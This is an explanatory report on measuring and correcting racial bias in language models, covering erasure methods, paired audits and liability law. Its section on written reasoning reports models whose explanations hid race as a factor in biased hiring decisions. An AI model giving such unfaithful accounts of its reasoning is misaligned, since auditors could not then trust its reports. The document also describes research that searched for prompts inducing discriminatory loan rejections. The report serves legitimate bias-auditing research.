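The model satisfies equal treatment but neither of the other definitions. It could achieve demographic parity by also referring 18 patients from group B who lack the symptom, about 16 of whom would be healthy, or by turning away 18 patients from group A who have the symptom, about 15 of whom would be ill.

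Equalizing error rates would also cause problems. To miss only 20% of the ill patients in group B, the model would have to refer about 40 patients without the symptom to find four more who are ill. It would then wrongly refer 55% of healthy patients in group B, making the other error rate unequal. Both corrections also treat patients with the same symptoms differently because of their race. A model that diagnosed everyone perfectly would have equal error rates, but would still violate demographic parity because 40% of one group and 20% of the other are ill.

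### Erasure can create unequal treatment

Although the model in this example ignores race, erasing race could still have an effect, depending on which data researchers use to fit the eraser.

Let each patient's activation have two numbers: race, which is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the symptom, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The average activations are (1, 0.38) and (−1, 0.20), so they differ by (2, 0.18). An eraser fitted on these patients deletes that whole direction, which includes a little of the symptom. Apart from its scale, only one linear reading then remains:

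remaining reading = symptom − 0.09 × race

Both groups now have an average reading of 0.29, as linear erasure requires. But a patient with the symptom now has a reading of 0.91 in group A and 1.09 in group B, whereas both had a symptom value of 1 before the edit. The edit made the averages equal by giving otherwise identical patients different readings based on their race.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If an attribute is associated with an outcome, a linear score that still predicts the outcome cannot have the same average for people with and without the attribute both in the whole population and among people with the same outcome. They tested LEACE on chest X-rays, with a chest tube as the attribute and a collapsed lung as the outcome. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.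 After erasure, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear models were less accurate at diagnosing a collapsed lung. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The same limit appears in the biographies that Belrose and colleagues used to test LEACE. They measured the difference between men and women in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Gender remained linearly erased across all the biographies, but that does not rule out a difference between men and women within a single profession, such as nursing.

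Fitting the eraser on paired texts avoids much of the problem. If every patient appears once as a member of each group, the symptom has the same average of 0.29 in both versions. The averages then differ only in the first number, so the eraser does not change the symptom. Karvonen and Marks similarly computed their race direction from Black and White versions of the same scenarios. Such an eraser pushes towards equal treatment instead of demographic parity, although it may miss proxies that the pairs do not contain.

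### When race carries medical information

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, examined methods that train a model to keep group membership out of its activations. They proved that when the test data come from the same population as the training data, such a method either removes nothing or reduces the model's performance. An ordinary, well-trained model encodes race only if race helps to predict the outcome in the training data. If the test data come from the same population, race helps there too, so removing it makes the predictions worse.

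They tested this with 660 training runs on five collections of medical images, two of which recorded patients' race. When training and test data came from the same population, the fairness method lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups. They then corrupted one group's training data and tested the models on clean data. The method helped that group only when the corruption affected the images, rather than the labels or the number of ill patients, and the group was easy to recognise.

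The proof does not depend on whether a model should use race. Jones and colleagues point out that populations can legitimately differ in how common a disease is and how it appears. Isley and colleagues likewise accept that group membership can improve predictions of medical risk. For example, a model that ignored race could underestimate a Black patient's risk of sarcoidosis.

However, race is a social category and only a rough proxy for the causes of disease. A model that relies on race may apply a group's average to a patient it does not fit, and may exaggerate that average, as GPT-4 did for sarcoidosis. Medical records also reflect doctors' past decisions. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* describes the dilemma facing someone who builds models to infer race from notes. Inferring race risks reinforcing racial categories, while ignoring it makes disparities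 impossible to measure.

Neither side has a good reason to discard clinical facts that are merely correlated with race, but erasing race could damage a model's representation of those facts if it mixes the two, as Ahsan and Wallace suspect. Race should be less necessary when a record contains the actual cause of a risk. Otherwise, clinicians would have to decide for each disease whether using race improves care enough to justify it.

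Erasing race also does not correct a model that predicts the wrong thing. Isley and colleagues mention an algorithm that used future health spending as a substitute for medical need. White patients spent more than equally sick Black patients, so an accurate forecast of spending would underestimate Black patients' needs even if the algorithm had no access to race.

### A model that failed to represent race

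In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its post-trained, or aligned, version. They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed with a stereotype, for example that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit stereotypes and, in the implicit prompts, pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

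| Result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts: agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts: paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

To find out why, the researchers studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations at "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score was the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". The aligned model scored 0.188 and the base model −0.022, so the aligned model treated the words more as colours. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it did represent race when the text made it clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race triggers the caution a model learned in post-training, and that ambiguous words don't trigger it.

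They tested this by strengthening the model's representation of race. Replacing the activations at "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. They also fine-tuned only the first 20 layers on 431 examples that used the words in a racial sense. This reduced implicit bias to 42.3% and agreement with explicit stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%, but the share of replies that did not answer the question rose from 0.7% to 3.7%.

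The results give qualified support to the idea that recognising race can reduce bias. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model agreed with most explicit stereotypes, so it lacked much of the caution that was supposed to explain the 70B model's behaviour. The fine-tuning examples also discussed racial disparities, for instance in how employers enforce workplace rules, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to recognise race. Replacing activations is a cleaner test, but its effect was smaller and each measurement used only 40 prompts.

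It is also unclear how much of the implicit bias is about race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model paired "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time, about as often as without that hint. The model may therefore have been repeating associations with the colour, such as darkness and danger. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for offensive text, but a pairing that meets it does not show that the model would treat Black people worse.

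### Why strengthening and neutralising race can both work

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralising race instead of strengthening it, but the two studies probably measured different biases. In the résumé study, the models favoured Black candidates. Sun and colleagues found a similar tendency when they replaced "black" and "white" with names. The aligned 70B model gave the negative word to the White name more often than to the Black name, which received it in only 38.5% of cases.

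Both results fit a model that favours Black people when it recognises race, and relies on negative associations with the word "black" when it does not. Neutralising the model's representation of race would remove the first bias, and strengthening it would reduce the second. If this explanation is right, strengthening the representation while a model reads résumés should widen the gap in favour of Black candidates, and neutralising it should not reduce the bias when words are ambiguous. Neither study tried the other's edit, so neither tested these predictions.

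Dialect is a more realistic case than ambiguous colour words. Cyberey and colleagues found that moving models towards African American English led to more convictions, while stating that a defendant was Black led to fewer. An edit that removes a model's response to stated race could therefore remove that reduction in convictions and leave the harm from dialect untouched.

### Blocking the use of race in one decision

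Erasing a model's knowledge of race would make that knowledge unavailable for every task, including recognising a racist request or explaining a health disparity. An alternative is to keep the knowledge in the model but block it from affecting a particular decision. Karvonen and Marks's edit can do this because it acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. An employer could apply it when the model judges résumés and switch it off for everything else.

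Isley and colleagues compared ways to block the use of gender without editing activations. One is to score two versions of each application and average them:

final score = w × score of the male version + (1 − w) × score of the female version

where w is between 0 and 1. Both versions of an application then always receive the same final score, so a paired test would find no gap for the cues that the researchers changed.

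Equal treatment had a drawback here. A model trained on the admissions officers' original scores rated female versions 0.67 points higher, on a scale from 4 to 20. This gap disappeared when the model also received detailed information about grades, work experience and recommendation letters. The model had apparently used gender as a substitute for information it lacked. Averaging removed the female versions' advantage without supplying the missing information.

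The researchers preferred to choose which information the model could use, rather than which to exclude. Language models rated each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, and a simple model predicted the admissions officers' scores from those ratings. To imitate biased training data, the researchers added up to 2.5 points on average to men's scores and subtracted as much from women's. The model based on the criteria still showed almost no gender gap, and it selected more women and better applicants than the averaging method did. However, the test favoured this approach because the researchers developed the criteria with the same admissions office whose scores they treated as correct. Biased training data could still distort the weight given to each criterion, for example by making the model undervalue public service if women do more of it.

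A hospital may need a model to ignore a patient's race in one decision and consider it in another. Race should not affect whether someone in pain receives medication, but a doctor who is considering sarcoidosis may want the model to take it into account. Permanently erasing race from the model would prevent the doctor from using it this way. Blocking race only for certain decisions allows both, but someone has to choose those decisions and test the block separately for each one.

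## How should a model used for serious decisions be audited?

An audit starts with the model's decisions, whether the aim is to test a block on race or to find out if the model needs one. Anyone who can prompt a model can run a paired test, even without access to its activations. The arithmetic is simple, but a test that looks sound can still be misleading.

### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the signal of race. In 900 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 60, only the White version succeeds, and in 40, only the Black version does. The gap in success rates is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of White applicants.

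If race made no difference, each of the 100 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the numbers of flips in the two directions, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2

Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so this gap is just significant. Gao and colleagues use a stricter version that first subtracts 1 from the difference, which lowers z to 1.9 and makes the gap no longer significant. The true gap could plausibly be from about 0 to 4 points, so the auditor needs more pairs. Their result for GPT-3.5-turbo is much clearer. There, 953 flips favored White names and 443 favored Black names, which gives a z of 13.6.

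If the true gap is 2 points and 10% of pairs flip, a test with 1,000 pairs will miss the gap about half the time. Finding it 80% of the time takes about 2,000 pairs, and finding a 1-point gap as often takes about 8,000.

The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 résumés, each with ten pairs of names, and the model reacted to all ten the same way, there would be only 100 independent results and z would fall to 0.63. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. Karvonen and Marks averaged results over four prompts that used the same résumés but calculated their error bars as if the four runs were independent, so the error bars are probably too narrow.

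Testing many models or groups makes false alarms more likely. If fourteen unbiased models were each tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, there would be a 51% chance that at least one showed a significant gap. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036, and the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

An average gap near zero can also hide gaps in opposite directions. If a model favours White applicants for management jobs and Black applicants for warehouse jobs, the two gaps may cancel out. An auditor can check for this by choosing subgroups before seeing the results and measuring the gap in each one.

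A gap that is not statistically significant may still exist. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, the decision changed with the name in 22 of 1,500 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10 (p = 0.83). The plausible range for the gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black applicants to 0.7 in favour of White applicants. That rules out a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, but a half-point gap might still matter to a lender with a million applicants.

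### Realistic prompts can bring back a gap

A large and well-analysed test can still use the wrong prompts. Karvonen and Marks began with a simple hiring prompt that told the model not to discriminate, and all four of their open models had racial gaps below 2 points. They then kept that instruction but added a real employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from about 2 points to 11. When the prompt included these details for Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points when averaged over four versions of the anti-bias instruction, and single combinations reached 15. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates.

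The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting all phrases that might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates, such as "from all backgrounds" in Meta's description, left gaps of similar size.

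Part of the increase may come from the acceptance rate. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline cases, so a slight preference changes few decisions. If race adds a small fixed amount to a candidate's log-odds of acceptance, then roughly

gap ≈ amount added × p × (1 − p)

where p is the acceptance rate. For Mistral, p × (1 − p) rises from 0.11 to 0.24, which would turn a gap of 2 points into one of about 4. The observed gap was 11, so the context probably did more than make the model stricter. Still, an auditor who tests a model at an acceptance rate of 90% learns little about how it will behave when an employer interviews one applicant in ten.

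The realistic prompts were still simpler than real hiring. Karvonen and Marks used 111 information technology résumés and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Their results are good evidence that passing a simple test is not enough, but they do not show how large a gap a particular employer should expect.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

The direction of the bias varies too. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported effects of race or ethnicity that the models did not mention in their reasoning, and all of these favoured the minority group. Other studies found either bias against minority groups or no bias.

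| Study | Models | Decision and signal of race | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Hiring, names | White candidates, by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Hiring, names | Nobody, or Black candidates by up to 3.0 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 models | Hiring with realistic details, names or colleges | Black candidates, by up to 12 points |
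| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 models | Hiring, loans and admissions, mostly names | Minority applicants, by 2 to 6 points where significant |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma-3-12B | Mortgages, names | Nobody, within about 0.7 points |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B | Admissions, names | White and Asian applicants |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Price offers, names | White sellers |

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for the preference for Black candidates. Wang and colleagues had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates whose résumés stated their race, gender and disability status. Each model made 70,800 comparisons across 177 occupations. The candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so a regression could estimate the weight of each attribute. The 20 post-trained models chose Black candidates 8% more often than equally qualified White candidates,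 about the same effect as eight extra months of education. In past field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White applicants.

In the ten models compared before and after post-training, the Black advantage grew fivefold, from about 2% to about 10%. This overstates the change in the models' priorities, because much of the increase came from the models applying all their preferences more consistently. Before post-training, they chose almost at random and gave little weight even to qualifications. Post-training multiplied the weight on race by 5.1 and the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, so race became only about 13% to 53% more important relative to qualifications.

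Gemma 2B and Llama-3-8B had also been post-trained, so post-training is not the whole explanation. How race is signaled also matters. In Cyberey and colleagues' simulated trials, stated race and dialect moved convictions in opposite directions.

An audit's result also depends on which output researchers measure. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for the same 2,484 résumés. On average, every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, although most recent studies of interview decisions find a preference for women. The job recommendations differed only slightly by gender. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" and "empathetic" that the researchers had added to the male and female versions. Racial gaps were less consistent across models than gender gaps.

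A single model's racial bias can vary by task. Gemma-3-12B showed no racial gap in mortgage decisions, but it favoured Black candidates in realistic hiring prompts and favoured minority applicants by about 5 points in admissions. An auditor therefore has to look for gaps in both directions. A company that corrected for an assumed bias against Black applicants could widen an existing gap in their favour.

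### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's explanations is an unreliable way to detect bias, because models don't reliably mention race when it affects their decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in settings where the decisions were significantly biased. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender.

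They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It recommended Black candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one setting, and changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision on 63 résumés. It never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning in those cases either. In one example, it recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams" but not for "Todd Baker", although their résumés were otherwise identical. It described Williams's experience in government and the military as transferable, but treated the same experience as a weakness in Baker. The names differ in gender as well as race, so the example does not show which difference affected the decision.

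In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace found the same omission. Raising the latent for Black patients greatly increased the predicted risk of belligerence, but no explanation contained a racial term. One instead cited stress and medication for a mental health condition. However, the prompt asked for the decision before the reasoning, so the explanations could only justify a decision the model had already given.

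Some models do mention race when explaining their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute as a reason in 6% of its answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a positive because it "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it mentioned the background but called it irrelevant, though race may still have affected the result. The researchers' automated check also sometimes confused mentioning an attribute with relying on it.

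If a model's explanation cites race, an auditor has something to investigate, but an explanation that omits race isn't evidence that the model is fair. Asking the model for its reasoning can still be worthwhile because it sometimes reduces the gap, as in the prompts about Meta.

### Looking inside a model that passes

Three studies from 2026 looked for signs of bias that a paired test might miss. Tripathy and Buckmann make the strongest claims. Their mortgage test found no gap in Gemma-3-12B's decisions or in its confidence in them, but the difference between the model's activations for Black and White names grew through the layers. The length of that difference rose from almost zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

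However, the steering that reversed nearly all of the model's approvals was very strong. The difference was only about 1% as large as the activations, so adding 40 times the difference changes an activation by about 40%, which is more than any change of name would. The same-race differences used as a placebo had much less effect, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the activations less. Scaling them to the same length would have separated the effect of race from the effect of a large disturbance. The model also rejected 73% of applicants before steering, and a large disturbance in any direction might push it towards its most common answer.

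To measure how race moves a model towards one of two candidates, Wang and colleagues started with two candidates described as White, male and not disabled, then changed the first candidate's race to Black. At each layer, they measured how far this change moved the last token's activation towards the answer "1" and away from "2". In Olmo-3-32B, post-training increased the effect of race by 0.440 in the last layer and by 0.184 on average across layers. The average increase was 0.094 for gender and 0.049 for disability, though the effect of disability fell by 0.083 in the last layer.

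These measurements agree with the model's decisions, but they are not fully independent evidence. The last layer's activation determines the answer almost directly, so measuring it is close to measuring the output. In early layers, a value near zero could mean that the model has not yet used race, or that it represents race in a direction unrelated to the words "1" and "2".

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in how models represent a user's expertise. They computed an "expertise" direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then asked three models questions from 20 professions, added statements in which the user said they were, for example, Black or White, and measured the projection on that direction. They compared this projection with the reading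 level of the answers, assuming that a model writes more complex answers for an expert.

The direction affects what the models do. Steering Gemma-2-2B along it raised the share of job candidates the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8%. The evidence about race is much weaker. According to the main text, Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black and Hispanic users. But according to the caption for the same results, the racial differences were not significant. Reading levels hardly varied by race. In the hiring task, neither expertise scores nor hiring rates differed significantly by race, although according to the text's conclusion the internal signals did.

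The hiring test was also too small to establish that decisions were fair. It used 111 résumés, and the margin of error for each group's hiring rate in Gemma-2-2B was about 9 points. Most of the gaps in the table above are smaller than that. A paired analysis would be more precise, but a larger output test may still find bias that a small one misses.

Reading a direction in a model doesn't show how the model uses it. For example, steering Llama-3-8B towards expertise made it hire more candidates, but without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. An auditor who measured only the scores would have predicted that steering towards expertise would lead to fewer hires.

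### Does hidden bias matter if the decisions are fair?

One objection to all three studies is that the decision harms a rejected borrower, whatever the activations were. If two identical applicants get the same answer, the model has treated them equally, and differences in its activations have harmed nobody. Any model that can discuss race must represent it somewhere, so a rule against such differences would fail every capable model. A large enough change to the activations will also change almost any decision.

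The model will also receive prompts that the audit did not test. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that did not mention race but would make Gemma-3-12B reject Black applicants. They ran the search four times and tested the best instruction from each on 500 new pairs.

| What the instruction favoured | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
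| "Social credibility", judged partly by name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| A name and location typical of past low-risk homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| The career and residence of the bank's most stable past customers | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| An "established mold" of a dependable borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The gap was largest when the instruction told the model to consider the name, which no honest lender would do. But a lender might well write something like the third instruction, which never mentions names and still produced a gap of 7.8 points. The model's information about race affected its decisions under these instructions, although it had not affected the original ones.

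The researchers also spent less than a dollar retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters, which made it systematically reject Black applicants. This result is weaker evidence of hidden bias, because the training explicitly rewarded those rejections. It mainly confirms that the model can tell the two sets of names apart.

The reply justifies testing more prompts, but it does not show that measuring activations predicts which prompts will cause trouble. Karvonen and Marks tried to make such predictions by using sparse autoencoders to check whether race or gender features already influenced models that looked fair with simple prompts. Models that these features influenced more tended to have larger gaps with realistic prompts. However, the researchers tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, and their predictions of which anti-bias instructions would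 fail were inconsistent. For now, a suspicious activation is a reason to run more paired tests, and only those tests can establish whether the model treats people differently.

### An audit, step by step

Because the representation of race is distributed, a null result from an internal test at one place in a model does not rule out an effect elsewhere. In Gemma-3-12B, steering did almost nothing in late layers but reversed decisions in the middle ones. Sparse autoencoders at four layers of the same model found no features recognisably about race. In Llama-3.1-8B, strong steering produced incoherent answers, so the experiment could not show whether race affected the model's decisions. An auditor who had run only one of these tests could have wrongly concluded that race played no role.

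A successful probe is equally inconclusive in the other direction, because a model can represent race without using it. And a correction that works in one setting may fail in the next, as Nguyen and Tan's did when they changed the prompt. A sensible audit therefore starts with the decisions, looks inside the model only to find further things to test, and repeats the tests after every correction:

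1. **Define the decision and the tolerance.** Before running anything, choose the groups, the definition of fairness and the largest acceptable gap, taking any legal requirements into account. Use these to calculate how many pairs the test needs.
2. **Collect realistic material.** Use the actual instructions and documents, and match the acceptance rate expected in practice.
3. **Signal race in several ways.** Include names, explicit statements, colleges, languages and dialect where they occur in real cases. Check whether the model recognises each signal, and prepare paraphrases and swaps between names of the same race as baselines.
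4. **Run the paired tests.** Count flips in both directions, allow for repeated use of the same documents and for multiple comparisons, and report the range of plausible gaps. The model passes only if that whole range lies within the tolerance. Where the system provides scores for "yes" and "no", compare those too, because they can shift without changing a decision.
5. **Change the context.** Repeat the tests with different employers, levels of selectivity, instructions and answer formats, and for every task the model will perform.
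6. **Read the explanations.** Follow up any mention of race, but do not treat its absence as reassurance.
7. **Look inside the model.** Test several layers and tokens with both probes and interventions. Compare each intervention with random and same-race directions of equal length, and check that the answers remain coherent. Turn anything suspicious into new paired tests.
8. **Retest after any correction.** Repeat steps 3 to 5 with prompts, signals of race and tasks that nobody used to develop the correction. Check other racial groups, gender and disability, and measure changes in acceptance rates, accuracy and general ability.
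9. **Repeat the audit when something changes.** A new model, a new instruction or a different set of applicants can all change the result.

Auditors can use language models to help search for unexpected signals in step 3. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications per task and suggest attributes that might affect the decision. Other models then wrote paired versions of applications to test each attribute, and discarded 42% of the suggestions because the changes had altered something else. The researchers found, among other effects, that loan applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English had an advantage of 2 to 5 points. Either preference could disadvantage some ethnic groups more than others. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected 85% of the hidden biases, so it is useful for finding problems but cannot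 certify that none remain.

The last step matters because providers often replace their models, and an audit of one model may not hold for its replacement. Gao and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

Only step 7 always requires access to the model's weights or activations. Step 8 requires it when the correction edits activations, as Karvonen and Marks's does. The two researchers could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only through the models' answers, so they had to develop and test their edit on open models. An outside auditor of a closed model faces the same limit. The auditor can find a gap, show which prompts produce it and test whether a new instruction removes it, but cannot check whether race still influences the model internally or apply an edit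 that might neutralise that influence.

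## Who can correct the bias, and who must?

Most employers and hospitals that use a closed model are in the same position as an outside auditor, unable to edit its activations. Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that the law should place responsibility on the organisations that deploy a model for a particular purpose. Their argument has four steps:

1. If racial bias came from a few neurons that acted the same way everywhere, the developer could remove it once and every user would benefit.
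2. Pruning worked less well the further the researchers moved from the original prompts, so the bias seems partly specific to each context and a general fix will fall short.
3. A developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and testing a use may require private data. The deployer chose the use and has the data.
4. The law should therefore hold the deployer liable, at least in part.

They support the second step by comparing models with people, whose biases have different causes in different settings. They link racial bias in policing partly to media coverage and to who joins the police. In hiring, they link it to beliefs about productivity and to social networks that keep news of a vacancy within one group.

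### Does the conclusion follow?

The pruning results only weakly support the second step, because selecting neurons across contexts may simply have yielded fewer of them. Other fixes have transferred better. Karvonen and Marks's race directions carried over from short invented scenarios to real résumés. Wang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the preference for Black candidates in comparisons across many occupations. Developers do most post-training, so they may be able to reduce such a preference for all their users at once.

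The third step is much stronger. Adding an employer's details to a hiring prompt widened the racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests, and no developer can test its model with every employer's details. This supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion better than their own experiment does. The conclusion would hold even if the model used a single representation of race for every task, because the prompt can change how much that representation affects the model's output.

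The fourth step is the weak point, because someone who knows about a bias can't always correct it. The deployer of a closed model can rewrite its instructions, delete names, average the scores of two versions of an application, or change supplier. But instructions are unreliable. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps even when prompts told the models not to discriminate. Editing activations requires the model's weights and staff who know how to use them. A hospital that knows the most about a bias may therefore have the least power to remove it.

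Making the hospital liable could still help if it puts pressure on the developer. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a model without test results, but a small clinic usually has to accept the developer's terms. It would make more sense to give each party the duties it can carry out. Developers would test common uses and fix what they can in training. Deployers would test their own prompts and documents, report any gaps, and stop using the model for a decision if nobody can close them.

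The word "deployer" can also cover two separate parties. In hiring, one company may train a general-purpose model, a second may build a screening tool on it, and an employer may use the tool. Ma and colleagues think the law could reasonably hold the second company liable. They think holding the first liable would be less effective unless it can obtain data about the specific use.

### The EU AI Act

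The EU AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A vendor that builds a résumé screener on someone else's language model would normally be the provider, and the employer would be the deployer. Ma and colleagues cite the Act to support their view, but its heaviest duties fall on the provider of the finished system. The Act fits their argument only if "deployer" includes such vendors.

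The Act treats many AI systems used in hiring, education and credit as high-risk. Providers of these systems must test them, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. Public bodies and lenders, among others, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

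None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

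The amended Act partly addresses the mismatch between knowledge and power. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Openly licensed general-purpose models are not exempt, and breaches can lead to fines. But the Act does not specify that this access includes weights or activations, and it gives no such right to an employer that only uses the finished system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises.

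Both providers and deployers may now process data about people's race to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Comparing a model's error rates for real patients of different races would probably need this permission, while a paired test with invented names rarely would. The permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

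### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools, which match applicants to jobs, discriminate by race, age and disability. The tools may not be language models, but the same question of whether the vendor is liable would arise if they were.

In 2024, a U.S. District Court allowed the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to argue that Workday counts as an "employer" under anti-discrimination law, and let the disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice excludes one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it. In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court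 Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law can make a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the judge on 10 November to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and points out that each customer switches on and configures the tools. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

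The case also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence when several companies share a system. The applicants asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, but in May 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge ruled that Workday did not control this data, although some of the third parties the applicants had approached for it had told them to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. If companies follow this advice, more testing may not give applicants more evidence.

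### Medical tools under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and paper flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or other protected traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

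This rule places the duty on the deployer, as Ma and colleagues recommend. But it is easier to apply to a formula with a separate term for race than to a language model. A model that reads whole clinical notes has no such term, though the notes may state or imply the patient's race. A cautious hospital would treat the model as covered by the rule and run paired tests, but the rule does not prescribe them.

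The duty is still in force. In June 2026, the health department announced that a court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity, but that the core protections remained (HHS, 2026). It is less certain how strictly officials will enforce them. The American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

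### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could, as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports. In September, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey (2025). The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the law firm Ogletree lists similar changes at the Interior and Agriculture departments.

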